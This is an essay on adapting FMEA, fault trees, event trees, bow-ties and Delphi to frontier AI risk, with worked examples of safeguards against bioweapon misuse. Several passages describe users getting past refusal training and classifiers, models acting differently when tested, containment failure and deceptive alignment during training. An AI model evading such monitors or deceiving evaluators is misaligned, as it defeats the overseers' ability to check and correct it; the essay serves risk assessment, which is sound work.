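# Fault trees, event trees, bow-ties, FMEA and Delphi applied to frontier AI risk

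## The techniques and the proposals to use them on AI

Fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the Delphi procedure are methods for working out how a system could cause an accident and how likely that accident is. Most date from the decades after the Second World War, and engineers still use them on aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts use several of these methods to list a system's possible accident sequences and estimate the likelihood and consequence of each. Since 2017 a fairly small group of researchers has proposed doing the same for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability).

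### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which also includes the chance that the source will cause damage. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is large in a rowboat and small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. They write risk as hazard divided by safeguards, more as a reminder that additional safeguards reduce a risk but never bring it to zero than as a formula for calculation. For an AI developer, a safeguard is any measure placed around a model or trained into it to prevent or limit harm.

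Harm is the damage that people suffer at the end of the chain. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, think AI developers have been careless with these distinctions. Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do, such as how well it performs on a test of hacking skill. Such a capability belongs on the hazard side. To estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know who would misuse the model, against whom, and what obstacles they would face.

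Kaplan and Garrick go on to turn risk into something an analyst can write down. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, or "set of triplets":

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

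They object to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of one death, yet hardly anyone would treat the two alike. They instead order the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. The resulting curve shows rare catastrophes that an average would hide.

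The table can never be complete, because nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to add a row for all the scenarios the analysts failed to think of, and to assign it a probability like any other. This is a partial remedy at best, and Garrick later still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But adding the row does make analysts estimate the probability of what they have missed, which seems useful for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

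They use "frequency" only for the outcome of repeated trials, such as how often a valve sticks in a thousand openings, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can therefore give a probability to something that has never happened, though that probability will be only as good as the knowledge it is based on.

### The five techniques

A domestic hot-water tank illustrates what each technique does. Suppose it has a thermostat, a cut-out that switches off the heater if the water gets too hot, and a relief valve that opens if the pressure gets too high.

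In FMEA, an analyst takes each part or function in turn, lists the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and traces the effects of each. For example, a water heater's thermostat can stick off, leaving the household with cold showers, or stick on and overheat the water. The technique comes from military and aerospace reliability work. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but warns that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation that developed it. The US Department of Defense's later standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), includes a further step, criticality analysis, in which the analyst ranks the failure modes by how much they matter.

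A fault tree starts with one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For a hot-water tank to burst, the heater must stay on and the relief valve must fail to open; the heater stays on only if the thermostat sticks and the cut-out also fails. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them must be present, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives an example in which a failed antiskid unit, a slippery runway and a severe crosswind together send a landing aircraft off the runway.

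Fault trees came out of the American missile programme. According to Boeing's guide, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the technique in 1962, and its first successful use was on the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Ericson (1999) attributes it to H. Watson, with A. Mearns, and dates it about a year earlier. Boeing later adapted the method to aircraft.

An event tree starts from a single initiating event and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. If a hot-water tank's thermostat sticks on, for example, the first branch is whether the cut-out trips and, if it doesn't, the next is whether the relief valve opens. Each path ends in an outcome, from a warm cupboard to a burst tank. The technique became prominent through the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open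 Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call that study the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees to the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its estimates later drew heavy criticism, but analysts still use the method of breaking a disaster into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them.

A bow-tie diagram shows the causes and consequences of an undesired event on one page. The event (here, "the water overheats") sits in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws safeguards, called barriers, across the paths that connect them to the event. The cut-out is a barrier on the left, between the stuck thermostat and the overheating. The relief valve is a barrier on the right, between the overheating and the burst. Bow-ties developed in the process industries (chemical plants, refineries,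 and offshore oil and gas), and Touzet and colleagues take their description of the method from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, like the technique for its simplicity and its focus on controls, but they also consider its simplicity a major limitation.

Delphi is a way of questioning experts. They give anonymous estimates with their reasons, see what the others wrote, and revise. A panel of heating engineers could use it to estimate how often an untested relief valve seizes after ten years when no one has records. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the procedure in the 1950s as an aid to forecasting. Its main advantage over an ordinary meeting is that people can disagree with senior colleagues anonymously.

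### How they fit together

An analyst could use all five on the same tank. The FMEA identifies possible failures, such as the thermostat sticking on, the cut-out failing or the valve seizing. The event tree puts those failures in order. Under each branch, the analyst can add a fault tree that explains why that safeguard might fail, for example because of scale in the valve or a badly wired cut-out. According to Touzet and colleagues, this pairing of event trees with fault trees is the typical arrangement in complex systems. A bow-tie then shows the result to people who won't read the trees but have to decide whether to pay for another valve.

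As an invented example, suppose the thermostat sticks on once in 20 years, the cut-out fails 1 time in 100 when it has to act, and the valve fails 1 time in 50. Multiplying the three gives one burst in every 100,000 years of a tank's operation. Adding an estimate of the injuries a burst would cause completes one row of Kaplan and Garrick's table. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In a house with hard water, scale might jam both the thermostat and the valve, and bursts would then be more frequent than calculated.

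For the three input numbers, Boeing's guide recommends using the operating histories of similar systems with identical or similar parts. Mature industries have plenty of these histories, but AI developers mostly do not. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data on new capabilities and new kinds of failure, and they recommend structured questioning of experts, including Delphi, as one way to cope. Expert questioning, which a boiler maker might use to fill an occasional gap, could therefore supply most of the figures in an AI developer's analysis. This is a reason for caution about the totals, even when the trees are well drawn.

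### Proposals for AI

The first proposals to use these techniques on AI predate today's language models. In two 2017 papers, Barrett and Baum applied fault trees and event trees to one scenario, in which a single extremely capable AI escapes control and destroys humanity. Koessler and Schuett note that most people in the field had this scenario in mind at the time.

Koessler and Schuett's own review, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was much broader. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, IEC 31010:2019, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed more than 100 techniques to ten. They included Delphi and the bow-tie but left out fault trees and event trees, which they thought were too simple on their own for the purpose. They wrote that the techniques would not be sufficient to assess catastrophic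 risks from AI, and that companies should also test their models directly for dangerous capabilities.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) returned to quantitative risk assessment and tried to rework it for AI. They accept that an assessor cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as one can with the generators and breakers of a power grid. Their framework starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. The assessor places each risk in a coarse band, such as an order of magnitude, where a reactor analyst might give a precise probability.

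Touzet and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, followed with a paper in December 2025. They give an AI example for each of the classical techniques. Their bow-tie has "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" at its centre. Above all, they want analysts to build scenarios and make numerical estimates together, because a probability means little without a description of the events it refers to.

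In the most recent contribution, from September 2026, Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop of 22 experts and list open questions instead of proposing another method. They think classical probabilistic risk assessment fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. It assumes that analysts can identify the ways a system will fail before it fails. That assumption does not hold for a model that works in open-ended settings, has opaque decision logic and makes errors that can look like correct answers.

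This reflects growing agreement to some degree, but among a small group of people. Papadatos and Murray of SaferAI signed both the December 2025 paper and the workshop report, which Wisakanto also signed. None of the four papers since 2023 lists an author at a company that builds frontier models. The people at these companies, who would have to draw the trees and who hold most of the evidence that would go into them, have had little part in this discussion.

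### The European Code of Practice

Those companies now have a legal reason to consider these techniques. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code was released on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by ordering the recall of a model.

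Measure 3.3 is the part of the Code relevant to fault trees and related techniques. Companies that sign the Code commit to modelling each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", building on the scenarios they have already developed and the evidence they have gathered. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Measure 3.3 does not name any technique, though the glossary's definition could describe an event tree.

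The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This definition is hard to apply in a field with no settled best practice. Jackson and colleagues report that there is currently no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

Measure 3.4, on estimating risk, is even looser about form and allows either numbers or a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical". Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must describe the results of its modelling in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Measure 3.3 does not specify whether a finished fault tree would be enough, or whether the AI Office could object to a report without one.

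## Setting the boundary and choosing a technique

The Code of Practice lets developers choose their own risk-modelling technique, but an analyst first has to decide what to analyse. A frontier model can be the whole system under study or one part of a larger system, and a technique that works on the larger system may fail on the model alone.

A hypothetical developer offers a general-purpose model over the internet. The model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer has three safeguards against this. The first is refusal training, which rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. The second is a classifier, a separate, smaller AI program that screens each exchange and blocks those that look dangerous. The third is account monitoring, in which software flags accounts with a suspicious pattern of use, and employees review them and close the worst.

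Suppose a determined user gets past each safeguard in 1 attempt in 10. For account monitoring, this means getting the help before a reviewer closes the account. These rates are illustrative and don't come from tests of a real product. They also depend on the user as much as on the safeguards. A bored teenager who types one blunt question would succeed less often, and a patient, well-funded team might succeed more often. The relief valve on a hot-water tank is simpler to assess because nobody is trying to defeat it.

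### Four possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary encloses only the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Refusal training is the only one of the three safeguards inside this boundary, and it is not a separate part, because it alters the same weights that produce everything else the model does. An analyst would have to use this boundary if the developer published the weights for anyone to download, because the download would not include the classifier or the reviewers.

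The next boundary encloses the deployed system, which consists of the model, its tools, the classifier, the monitoring software and the customer interface. Jackson and colleagues choose this boundary, and they expect most risk modelling to cover the tools, interfaces and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model carry out longer tasks) as well as the model.

Drawing the boundary around the company adds the people who run the system, including the reviewers, the manager who decides how many of them to hire, and the committee that approves a release. The analysis can then also cover failures such as managers shrinking the review team to save money while the queue of flagged accounts grows.

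The widest boundary covers society, including the user, rival developers, laboratory suppliers, the police and the health service. Harm occurs at this level, so an analyst who stops at the deployed system can estimate how often the system gives dangerous help, but not how bad the consequences would be, which is Kaplan and Garrick's third question.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the difficulty of drawing these boundaries in practice as one of the field's unsolved problems. An organisation following the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 should determine whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI. But Microsoft and Google are both producers and providers, and a customer who retrains a model for a new purpose partly becomes a producer too.

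There is also no standard way to list what an AI system depends on. Suppose the invented developer rents its classifier from a second firm, and a third firm builds a medical chatbot on the model and adds its own search tool. Each firm could draw a sensible boundary around its own product, yet all three could overlook whether the classifier checks the search tool's results. Ziosi and colleagues warn of blind spots where components connect in this way. Some people have proposed an AI "bill of materials", a list of components and their origins, but it is not yet standard.

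### Five conditions

Engineers developed the classical techniques for systems that largely met five conditions. The system could be divided into parts with known functions. Analysts could list in advance how each part might fail, knew which failures tended to occur together, and had records of how often each occurred. The system also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was assessing it. Reactors and aircraft never met all five conditions perfectly, but they came close enough for the results to be useful.

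The strongest argument against applying these techniques to AI is that a neural network is hard to divide into meaningful parts. An engineer can combine the failure rates of a power grid's parts. Wisakanto and colleagues think the same approach can work for traditional software, whose modules have defined functions, but not for a neural network, whose internal parts nobody designed. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" because the developer supplies data and computing power, and an optimisation procedure sets the parameters. Engineers of a web search engine can explain what each file of code does and investigate why a particular result came up, but developers of a frontier model have only a minimal ability to explain what its parts do or why it produced a particular output.

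A neural network has layers, and researchers can switch off units within a layer to see what changes, but these parts have no assigned functions that they could fail to perform. Nobody gave the fortieth layer the job of declining requests about pathogens, for example, so there is no specification against which to count its failures. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal units do, might eventually supply such specifications. According to both papers, it has not done so yet.

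This seems decisive against a fault tree of the weights, but much weaker against one of the deployed system. An engineer can include a pump in a fault tree as a single part without knowing what is inside, provided there is some evidence of how often it fails. An analyst can treat the model the same way, alongside a classifier and a monitoring queue that people did set up for a purpose. A company is even easier to divide, because its teams have written duties. Society also has agencies and suppliers with their own duties, though nobody designed how they fit together.

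Listing failures in advance is also difficult, because a general-purpose model can do so many different things. Jackson and colleagues point to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of potential and observed AI risks, many of which overlap. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a model may find new ways to fail, such as meeting its objective by a route its designers never considered.

The safeguards' failures are easier to list. A classifier can miss a dangerous exchange, block a harmless one, respond too late or go offline, and these four failures probably cover most of what matters. In a company, an analyst can list the mistakes a reviewer might make more easily than those a board might make. For society, the list of possible failures has no natural end. Ziosi and colleagues want analysts to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but describe the methods for anticipating misuse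 as immature.

Another difficulty is knowing which failures tend to occur together. If the invented developer's safeguards fail independently, the user gets past all three in 1 attempt in 1,000. If one way of disguising the request works against all three, the figure could be as high as 1 in 10. Touzet and colleagues name dependence between the steps of a scenario as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. A developer can at least investigate this dependence in the deployed system by running the same attacks against all the safeguards and counting how often they fail together.

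Dependence is harder to measure in a company, where safeguards may rely on the same budget. Koessler and Schuett point out that a company expecting financial trouble may be tempted to reduce its safety efforts. Such a cut could weaken every safeguard at once. Across society, one developer's release may lead a rival to release sooner, and attackers may learn from another attacker's success.

Estimating a failure rate requires many trials of the same part under similar conditions. A developer can run thousands of attacks on its model and count the successes, but the resulting rate applies only to that version of the model and those attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that a model's decision rules keep changing. A new release or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can alter them, and in advanced cases the AI might alter them itself. They conclude that the usual calculation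 of mean time between failures is insufficient. To estimate how much a model adds to an existing society-wide danger, an analyst also needs to know how often the harm would occur without the model, and Touzet and colleagues note that data on this are lacking too.

Finally, an AI model might behave better when it recognises a test, which a relief valve cannot do, and the people who attack the model certainly respond to what they find. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model that detects phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords and similar information. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures when they design the 101st attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as identical repetitions will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Similarly, the figure of 1 in 10 could be right at first and badly wrong within days, once somebody has posted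 a method that works. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may adapt too, by trying to game the thresholds and definitions that determine how strictly a regulator treats them.

The verdicts below are rough judgements on how well each boundary meets each condition.

| Condition | Weights | Deployed system | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts have known functions | No | Yes, if the model counts as one sealed part | Mostly | Partly; nobody designed the whole |
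| Analysts can list failures in advance | No | For most safeguards, but not for the model | For routine work | No |
| Analysts know which failures go together | No | Seldom, but they can test for it | No | No |
| Failure rates exist | Only for particular tests | From attack tests and usage logs; they date quickly | For routine tasks, if someone counts | For some familiar harms; not for unprecedented ones |
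| Assessment leaves behaviour unchanged | Doubtful | No; users adapt | No; managers and staff adapt | No; attackers and rivals adapt |

No boundary meets all five conditions. The deployed system comes closest, largely because the developer chose its parts and can test them together. That makes it the most promising place for an FMEA or a fault tree. An analyst who needs to estimate harm will have to draw a wider boundary, where more of the entries are based on opinion.

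### The dispute over which techniques to use

The first people to propose fault trees for AI drew the boundary about as wide as it will go. The top event in Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It occurs only if six conditions all hold:

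- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Humans build an AI capable of starting that process.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Some of these conditions concern the AI, some its developers and some the rest of the world. Containment, for example, could include other AIs that step in to stop the first. None of the conditions is a part with a failure rate, but the tree is still useful because it shows that preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false and did not estimate probabilities because many of the values were so uncertain.

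Barrett and Baum (2017) make the general case for fault trees and event trees in a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*. They concentrate on the human process of developing AI because it resembles the development of other emerging technologies, such as synthetic biology. One of their event trees has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a decisive breakthrough might come. They concede that there will be no data for large portions of any such tree, and suggest asking AI experts about its structure and experts in technological forecasting about the numbers.

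Koessler and Schuett object that trees reduce a catastrophe to yes-or-no events in straight causal chains, although one may well result from economic and political interactions. They also criticize Barrett and Baum for giving no criteria for choosing these techniques over others. Under their own stated criteria, a technique had to apply to harm to society as well as to business losses, which ruled out financial measures such as value at risk, and had to give proper weight to rare, extreme events.

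Koessler and Schuett also excluded methods for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could lead to catastrophe if an employee did it badly. They dropped many hardware reliability methods too, because they thought hardware failures were much less critical to catastrophic AI risk. Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can handle interactions between events, combine different people's views and clarify future developments. They preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones, but thought companies should at least try to produce some numbers.

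They then graded the ten survivors:

| Koessler and Schuett's grade | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Delphi; risk matrices (grids that rank risks by likelihood and consequence); risk typologies and taxonomies |
| Recommended | Bow-ties; scenario analysis; causal mapping; the fishbone method (a diagram that groups the causes of an event by category) |
| Encouraged | STPA (a method that looks for unsafe control instead of broken parts); checklists; cross-impact analysis (expert estimates of how one event changes the chance of another) |

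Koessler and Schuett did not select FMEA, fault trees or event trees, although they mention event trees as a way of developing scenarios. Part of the reason is that these techniques overlap with ones they recommended. A fault tree forms the left side of a bow-tie and an event tree the right, while FMEA overlaps with the bow-tie and the fishbone method, both of which also provide a diagram.

The objection that fault trees and event trees are too simple is harder to defend. Koessler and Schuett recommend the bow-tie even though they say it assumes a linear causal chain and does not suit problems such as competition between companies, so it is not obvious why simplicity should count against the trees. Their better argument for the bow-tie is that it focuses on safeguards and takes little time to draw. They also acknowledge that variations on the two trees could be very useful.

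Touzet and colleagues list FMEA, fault trees and event trees among the techniques relevant to AI. However, their FMEA and fault tree examples are not set at the boundary of the deployed system, where these techniques have the best chance of working. The FMEA example treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour, as a component that can fail. This takes the analyst back towards the weights, where there are no separate functions to inspect. The fault tree has the destabilisation of a democratic election as its top event, so it has to cover voters and media platforms.

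The two papers disagree more directly about Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and records the spread of results. Koessler and Schuett rejected it as a separate technique because they think it neglects low-probability risks, while Touzet and colleagues want to use it to carry uncertainty through fault trees and event trees. The objection seems to apply more to careless use than to the method. A simulation can produce rare catastrophes if its inputs allow for them and the analyst runs it often enough, but it cannot reveal a catastrophe that the analyst left out of the model.

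Much of the dispute over trees depends on where the analyst sets the boundary. Koessler and Schuett judged them as explanations of how AI could cause a catastrophe, with governments and markets included, and their criticism is persuasive for that purpose. How a user might get past three particular safeguards is a far narrower question, and a diagram of yes-or-no events might well be adequate for it, at least as a first attempt.

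### Whether the exclusions still hold

Koessler and Schuett expected that some of their exclusions might need to change. They said companies should reconsider the methods for routine human tasks if employees came to oversee a dangerous AI system or the way people use it. The hardware-reliability methods would also merit reconsideration if, for example, controls were built into hardware, one AI system was used to control another that is dangerous, or AI was used in critical infrastructure.

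The hypothetical developer meets two of these conditions, assuming its model counts as dangerous. Its classifier is an AI system that constrains another, and its reviewers oversee how people use the model. It might also meet the infrastructure condition without taking any action itself if a customer, such as a grid operator, connected the model to its control systems. A company that relies on refusal training alone would not meet the conditions on oversight by employees or by another AI.

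For real companies, the answer depends on what each has built since 2023 and how heavily the company relies on it. Touzet and colleagues (2025) give the example of a release process in which an automated "policy engine" checks a model's outputs and a policy team monitors them after release. This process would satisfy both oversight conditions, but it is weak evidence of what companies actually run because it is only an illustration. Koessler and Schuett listed human review and account suspension among possible controls in 2023, and some companies may already have been close to meeting the condition on employees then.

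Where a company does meet the conditions, the case for leaving out FMEA and the trees is weaker, though some of it remains. A classifier that screens every exchange has a fixed job and can fail at it, much like the cut-out on a water heater. Reviewing flagged accounts is a routine task with potentially grave consequences, and the company could measure staff performance by slipping known cases into the queue and counting how many are missed. The objection about complex interactions still applies to any analysis that extends to markets and governments. If the classifier is itself a neural network, an analyst cannot take it apart any more than they can the model it screens, so its failure rate has to come from testing.

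## Listing failure modes with FMEA

Once an analyst has defined the boundary of the deployed system, FMEA is a natural first technique, because it requires little more than a list of functions and some idea of how each could go wrong. The result is a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI developers, proposes using FMEA at the start of development. Developers often discover ethical defects only in late testing, when fixing them causes more delay and expense.

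### The worksheet, column by column

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes seven steps that correspond roughly to the worksheet's columns. The analyst first writes down what a part or process step should do, called its function, and then how it could fail to do so. The wording of the function affects what counts as a failure. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as a success when an AI system with incomplete reasoning declines to answer or passes the question to a person. An analyst who wrote "answers every question" in the first column would have to record the same event as a failure.

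The next columns list each failure mode's cause, its effect, and the current control, which is whatever already prevents the failure or detects it. Analysts can easily overestimate controls. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk-management standards expect an organisation to consider how well each control works and how it might fail. People in older industries know how controls perform from operating experience, but for frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence "severely limited".

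The analyst then scores the failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed until it does harm). In most versions, including the one in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, a high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure. Rismani and colleagues describe the reverse, where a high score means that the failure is likely to be detected, although they also treat a high total as a high risk. An analyst who followed their description literally would give the failures that are hardest to detect the lowest detection scores, and so understate their risk.

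The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN). The last column is for an action, and the team scores the row again after carrying it out.

The worksheet below covers four failure modes of the invented developer's safeguards. Its scores, like the 1-in-10 failure rates behind them, are illustrative.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current control | Severity × occurrence × detection | Action |
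|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: the model declines dangerous requests | It helps with a disguised request | Training examples did not include this disguise | A dangerous answer goes to the classifier | Classifier; account monitoring | 10 × 8 × 3 = 240 | Add new disguises to the training |
| Classifier: blocks dangerous exchanges | It lets one through | The exchange resembles ordinary laboratory work | The user gets dangerous help | Account monitoring | 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 | Retrain it on missed exchanges |
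| Classifier: lets harmless exchanges through | It blocks a harmless question | The threshold is too strict | A biology student gets no answer | Customer complaints | 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 | Adjust the threshold |
| Account monitoring: reviewers close dangerous accounts | A reviewer clears a dangerous account | A long queue leaves one minute per case | The user keeps access | None | 10 × 8 × 9 = 720 | Have a second reviewer recheck a sample |

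An occurrence score of 8 here means 1 failure in 10 attempts by a determined user. Severity measures the worst outcome if nobody catches the failure, and detection measures the chance that nobody catches it. All three rows about dangerous help therefore score 10 for severity and 8 for occurrence, and they differ only in detection. The reviewer's mistake ranks highest because nobody looks at the account afterwards.

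This result is useful because it points to an overloaded review queue, which a developer might neglect in favour of work on the model. But the 3 in the first row is right only if the classifier usually catches what the model lets through. If the same disguise works on both, the 3 is much too low. FMEA considers failures one at a time, so the worksheet has no place for this combination, which a fault tree can represent.

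### Why the risk priority number misleads

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 and looks like a measurement. The digital-health paper credits it with enabling "objective comparison across risks". But suppose one failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, while another scores 5, 5 and 4:

10 × 2 × 5 = 100

5 × 5 × 4 = 100

The two failures get the same priority even though only the first is catastrophic. The RPN can even put failures in the wrong order. If the analyst adds a row for the classifier going offline while exchanges continue unscreened, that row might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection. Its RPN would be 30, below the 36 for the biology student's blocked question.

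FMEA scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose two failures both have a priority of 100, and only the first has a severity of 10. If a committee relabelled the top severity grade as 20, the order of the grades would stay the same, but the first failure's priority would rise to 200 while the second's stayed at 100. The priority is not much use if it depends on an arbitrary choice of label.

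FMEA ranks can be far from proportional to the quantities they represent. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a group of particle-therapy specialists, includes the scales that medical physicists use for radiotherapy. On these scales, moving from rank 1 to rank 3 for occurrence raises the frequency of a failure from 0.01% to 0.05%, a factor of five. The same move for detection raises the chance that a failure goes unnoticed from 0.01% to 0.5%, a factor of fifty. Either move triples the RPN. The report still calculates RPNs, but acknowledges that the scores are "ordinal quantities" that experts assign, not direct measurements of physical risk.

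If each step on all three scales stood for a tenfold increase, an analyst could properly add the ranks, because adding orders of magnitude multiplies the quantities, but multiplying the ranks would still be wrong. Where actual rates exist, the analyst can use those instead. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, though they warn that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running software) are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Kaplan and Garrick objected to such products because an average doesn't show those few catastrophic failures.

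Ford introduced FMEA to the car industry in the mid-1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with "action priority", a lookup table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. A team that takes no action on a high-priority failure has to record why the existing controls are adequate.

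This seems a clear improvement, because a frequent nuisance can no longer outrank a rare catastrophe just because its scores multiply to a higher number. A committee still had to judge where "high" ends and "medium" begins, and it did so for cars, so an AI developer would need its own table. The developer might also want to reconsider giving detection the least weight, since only detection separates the three most serious rows of the invented worksheet.

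### Trials on AI systems

The first people to use FMEA on AI were mostly looking for discrimination and other social harms. Koessler and Schuett credit Raji and colleagues (2020) and Li and Chignell (2022) with adapting it. Rismani and colleagues describe one strand of this literature that discusses the benefits of FMEA for a company's internal audits of its machine-learning systems, as Raji's paper does, and another that illustrates how FMEA could uncover fairness failures, as Li and Chignell's does. Fairness fits the worksheet reasonably well, because an analyst can write "makes errors equally often for men and women" in the function column and check it by counting. But an illustration shows only that people can fill in the table, not that they would find problems they would otherwise have missed.

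Rismani and colleagues then interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, mostly large multinationals, between June and August 2022. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA with the example of a car tyre, then ten minutes discussing how the participant might apply it to a system they had already assessed. Overall, the researchers found that FMEA and STPA could give structure to risk assessment, but that the fast pace of the industry would make them hard to adopt.

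These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so they are weak evidence about how well FMEA works. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier, less favourable study by Martelaro and colleagues, which concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

The participants' accounts of their own companies may be more informative. Some ethics reviews were optional. One product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers had to check a dataset that several products shared, and an ethicist described teams that assessed a component but had no power to act on their findings. A worksheet would not solve this, because the actions listed in its last column are useful only if somebody has the authority to carry them out. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and others then tried parts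 of both techniques on the development of a text-to-image model. They presented this as a case study and said it was not a full analysis.

In more recent work on agents built on language models, Pan and colleagues offer an "AI-FMEA" of twelve failure modes, with columns for causes, signs of trouble and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, an attempt to obtain credentials is a sign of trouble, and the controls include an independent check before the agent acts. The table has no scores, which may be wise, since Pan and colleagues say elsewhere that people rarely record how much use a system gets. Ten reported incidents could come from a hundred tasks or a million, so an analyst cannot turn them into an occurrence score.

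*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agents' failures, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated. One of its four severity criteria is whether people could detect the failure before harm occurs, so an analyst who copied the ratings into an FMEA worksheet and then scored detection separately would count detection twice.

The only experiment is *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which used a scheme adapted from FMEA to sort the alarms from a running system. The system read bundles of documents for a financial audit, some with errors planted by the researchers. Over 220 runs, fixed rules sent 10,210 findings of marginal severity to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number of findings people would have to investigate by a factor of 43.

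However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together masked the signal. The sorting was efficient, but it covered only the failures that the monitors could detect. Boston and colleagues had replaced FMEA's detection score with "exposure", meaning how widely a failure's effects spread. That is reasonable for sorting alarms, since every alarm is a failure that some monitor has already detected. But someone who reads only the sorted list could not tell what is missing from it. The 43-fold saving may also not carry over to other systems, since the experiment used one early-stage system and artificial documents, and four of its five authors work at the company Reins AI.

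### Deceptive alignment as a failure mode

Touzet and colleagues give a much more ambitious example, whose failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs". Deceptive alignment means a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing different aims that it would act on later. The component in their row is the training procedure that uses reviewers' ratings. The cause is that this procedure rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the AI takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

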